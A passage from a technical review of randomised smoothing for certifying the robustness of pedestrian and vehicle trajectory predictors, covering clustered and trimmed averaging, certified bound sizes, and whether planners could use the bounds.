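The attacks may have been weaker than possible. Some smoothed models had a lower error under attack than without one, as ADAPT did with heavy noise. An attack that starts from the unaltered path and tries to raise the smoothed predictor's error shouldn't lower it, so the team probably computed its attacks on the unsmoothed models. An adaptive attacker, who would target the smoothed models directly, could do more damage.

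### A certificate for vehicle forecasts

Averaging causes another problem at junctions, where a car may either turn or wait. The average of the two futures could be a car stopped halfway through the turn, which neither driver would do. Figueiredo and colleagues therefore group the noisy forecasts into clusters, average within each cluster and return one of the averages at random, favouring larger clusters. They then calculate a lower limit on the probability that the result stays inside a set of boxes, one per cluster.

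Within each cluster, the method discards a share α of the values at each end of every coordinate's range before averaging. This trimming has a large effect on the guarantee. Suppose there is one cluster, its box contains 85% of the noisy forecasts, and the radius is half of σ. Under the worst permitted attack, the share in the box may fall to 70%. Without trimming, the guarantee for an average of 30 forecasts requires all 30 to be inside the box, which almost never happens. With α = 0.2, at least 24 must be inside, and the guaranteed probability is about 17%. With α = 0.4, only 18 must be inside, and the probability rises to about 92%.

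One study applied randomised smoothing to TrajFlow, a predictor that produces many possible futures, using the L-GAP data. The noise affects 18 numbers, the acceleration and curvature at each of nine steps, so the certified radius limits changes to these controls and doesn't translate directly into metres of displacement.

In a separate test on 200 ordinary scenes, a simulated decision rule let the self-driving car go if the predictor gave at least a 95% probability that the other driver would wait. With clustering, the car went and the other driver turned anyway in 2.5% of scenes, compared with 7.5% for plain averaging and 16.5% for trimmed averaging without clusters. Clustering helped because it preserved uncertainty and made the car more cautious. The scenes contained no attacks, so the test measured the quality of the smoothed forecasts, not their certified robustness.

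### Could a planner use the bounds?

The pedestrian boxes seem too large for a planner that has to avoid every position inside them. A neighbour enters the boxes in roughly half the Trajnet++ scenes, although the smoothed forecasts collide in only 8% to 11%. A car that treated every such case as a threat would brake far too often. The boxes are this large even though the permitted change is only a few centimetres per waypoint.

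The linear forecaster gives a rough idea of the problem for cars. A radius of 0.5 m covers changes of only 8 cm per coordinate, and the best certified bound any exact rule can have at that radius is about ±0.78 m three seconds ahead, which might just keep the forecast in its lane. Covering changes of 20 cm requires a radius of 1.26 m, which increases the bound to ±1.96 m, a range wider than a 3.7 m lane. Much of that width comes from converting between norms, since the least-squares rule's actual worst error under a 20 cm attack is only 1.20 m. A real predictor could have a narrower lateral bound if it relies on the map, but nobody seems to have measured this for a car with a radius that large.

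TrajRS avoids large boxes, but a planner can't use its certificate while driving because checking whether a forecast is safe requires knowing the true future. Even in testing, the certificate covers the vote among noisy copies, not the forecast the method returns. The certificate is therefore better suited to comparing predictors before deployment.

Computing time is less of an obstacle than bound size, at least for small models. Bahari and colleagues found that a smoothed EqMotion forecast with 100 copies took 0.10 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 0.07 seconds for an ordinary forecast. TrajRS used 10,000 copies for its best-of-20 tests.

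Some of the benefit may not require a certificate. Bahari and colleagues tested their diffusion model on a simulated robot moving through a crowd. Noise in the observed positions raised the robot's collision rate from 13.1% to 21.0%, and cleaning the observations with the model lowered it to 15.1%. The noise was not an attack, and the robot didn't use the certified boxes, so this improvement too was measured rather than certified.

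None of these studies smoothed an adversarially trained trajectory predictor. If adversarial training made the forecasts from noisy inputs agree more closely, the boxes would be smaller at the same radius. A developer could check this without choosing an attack target.
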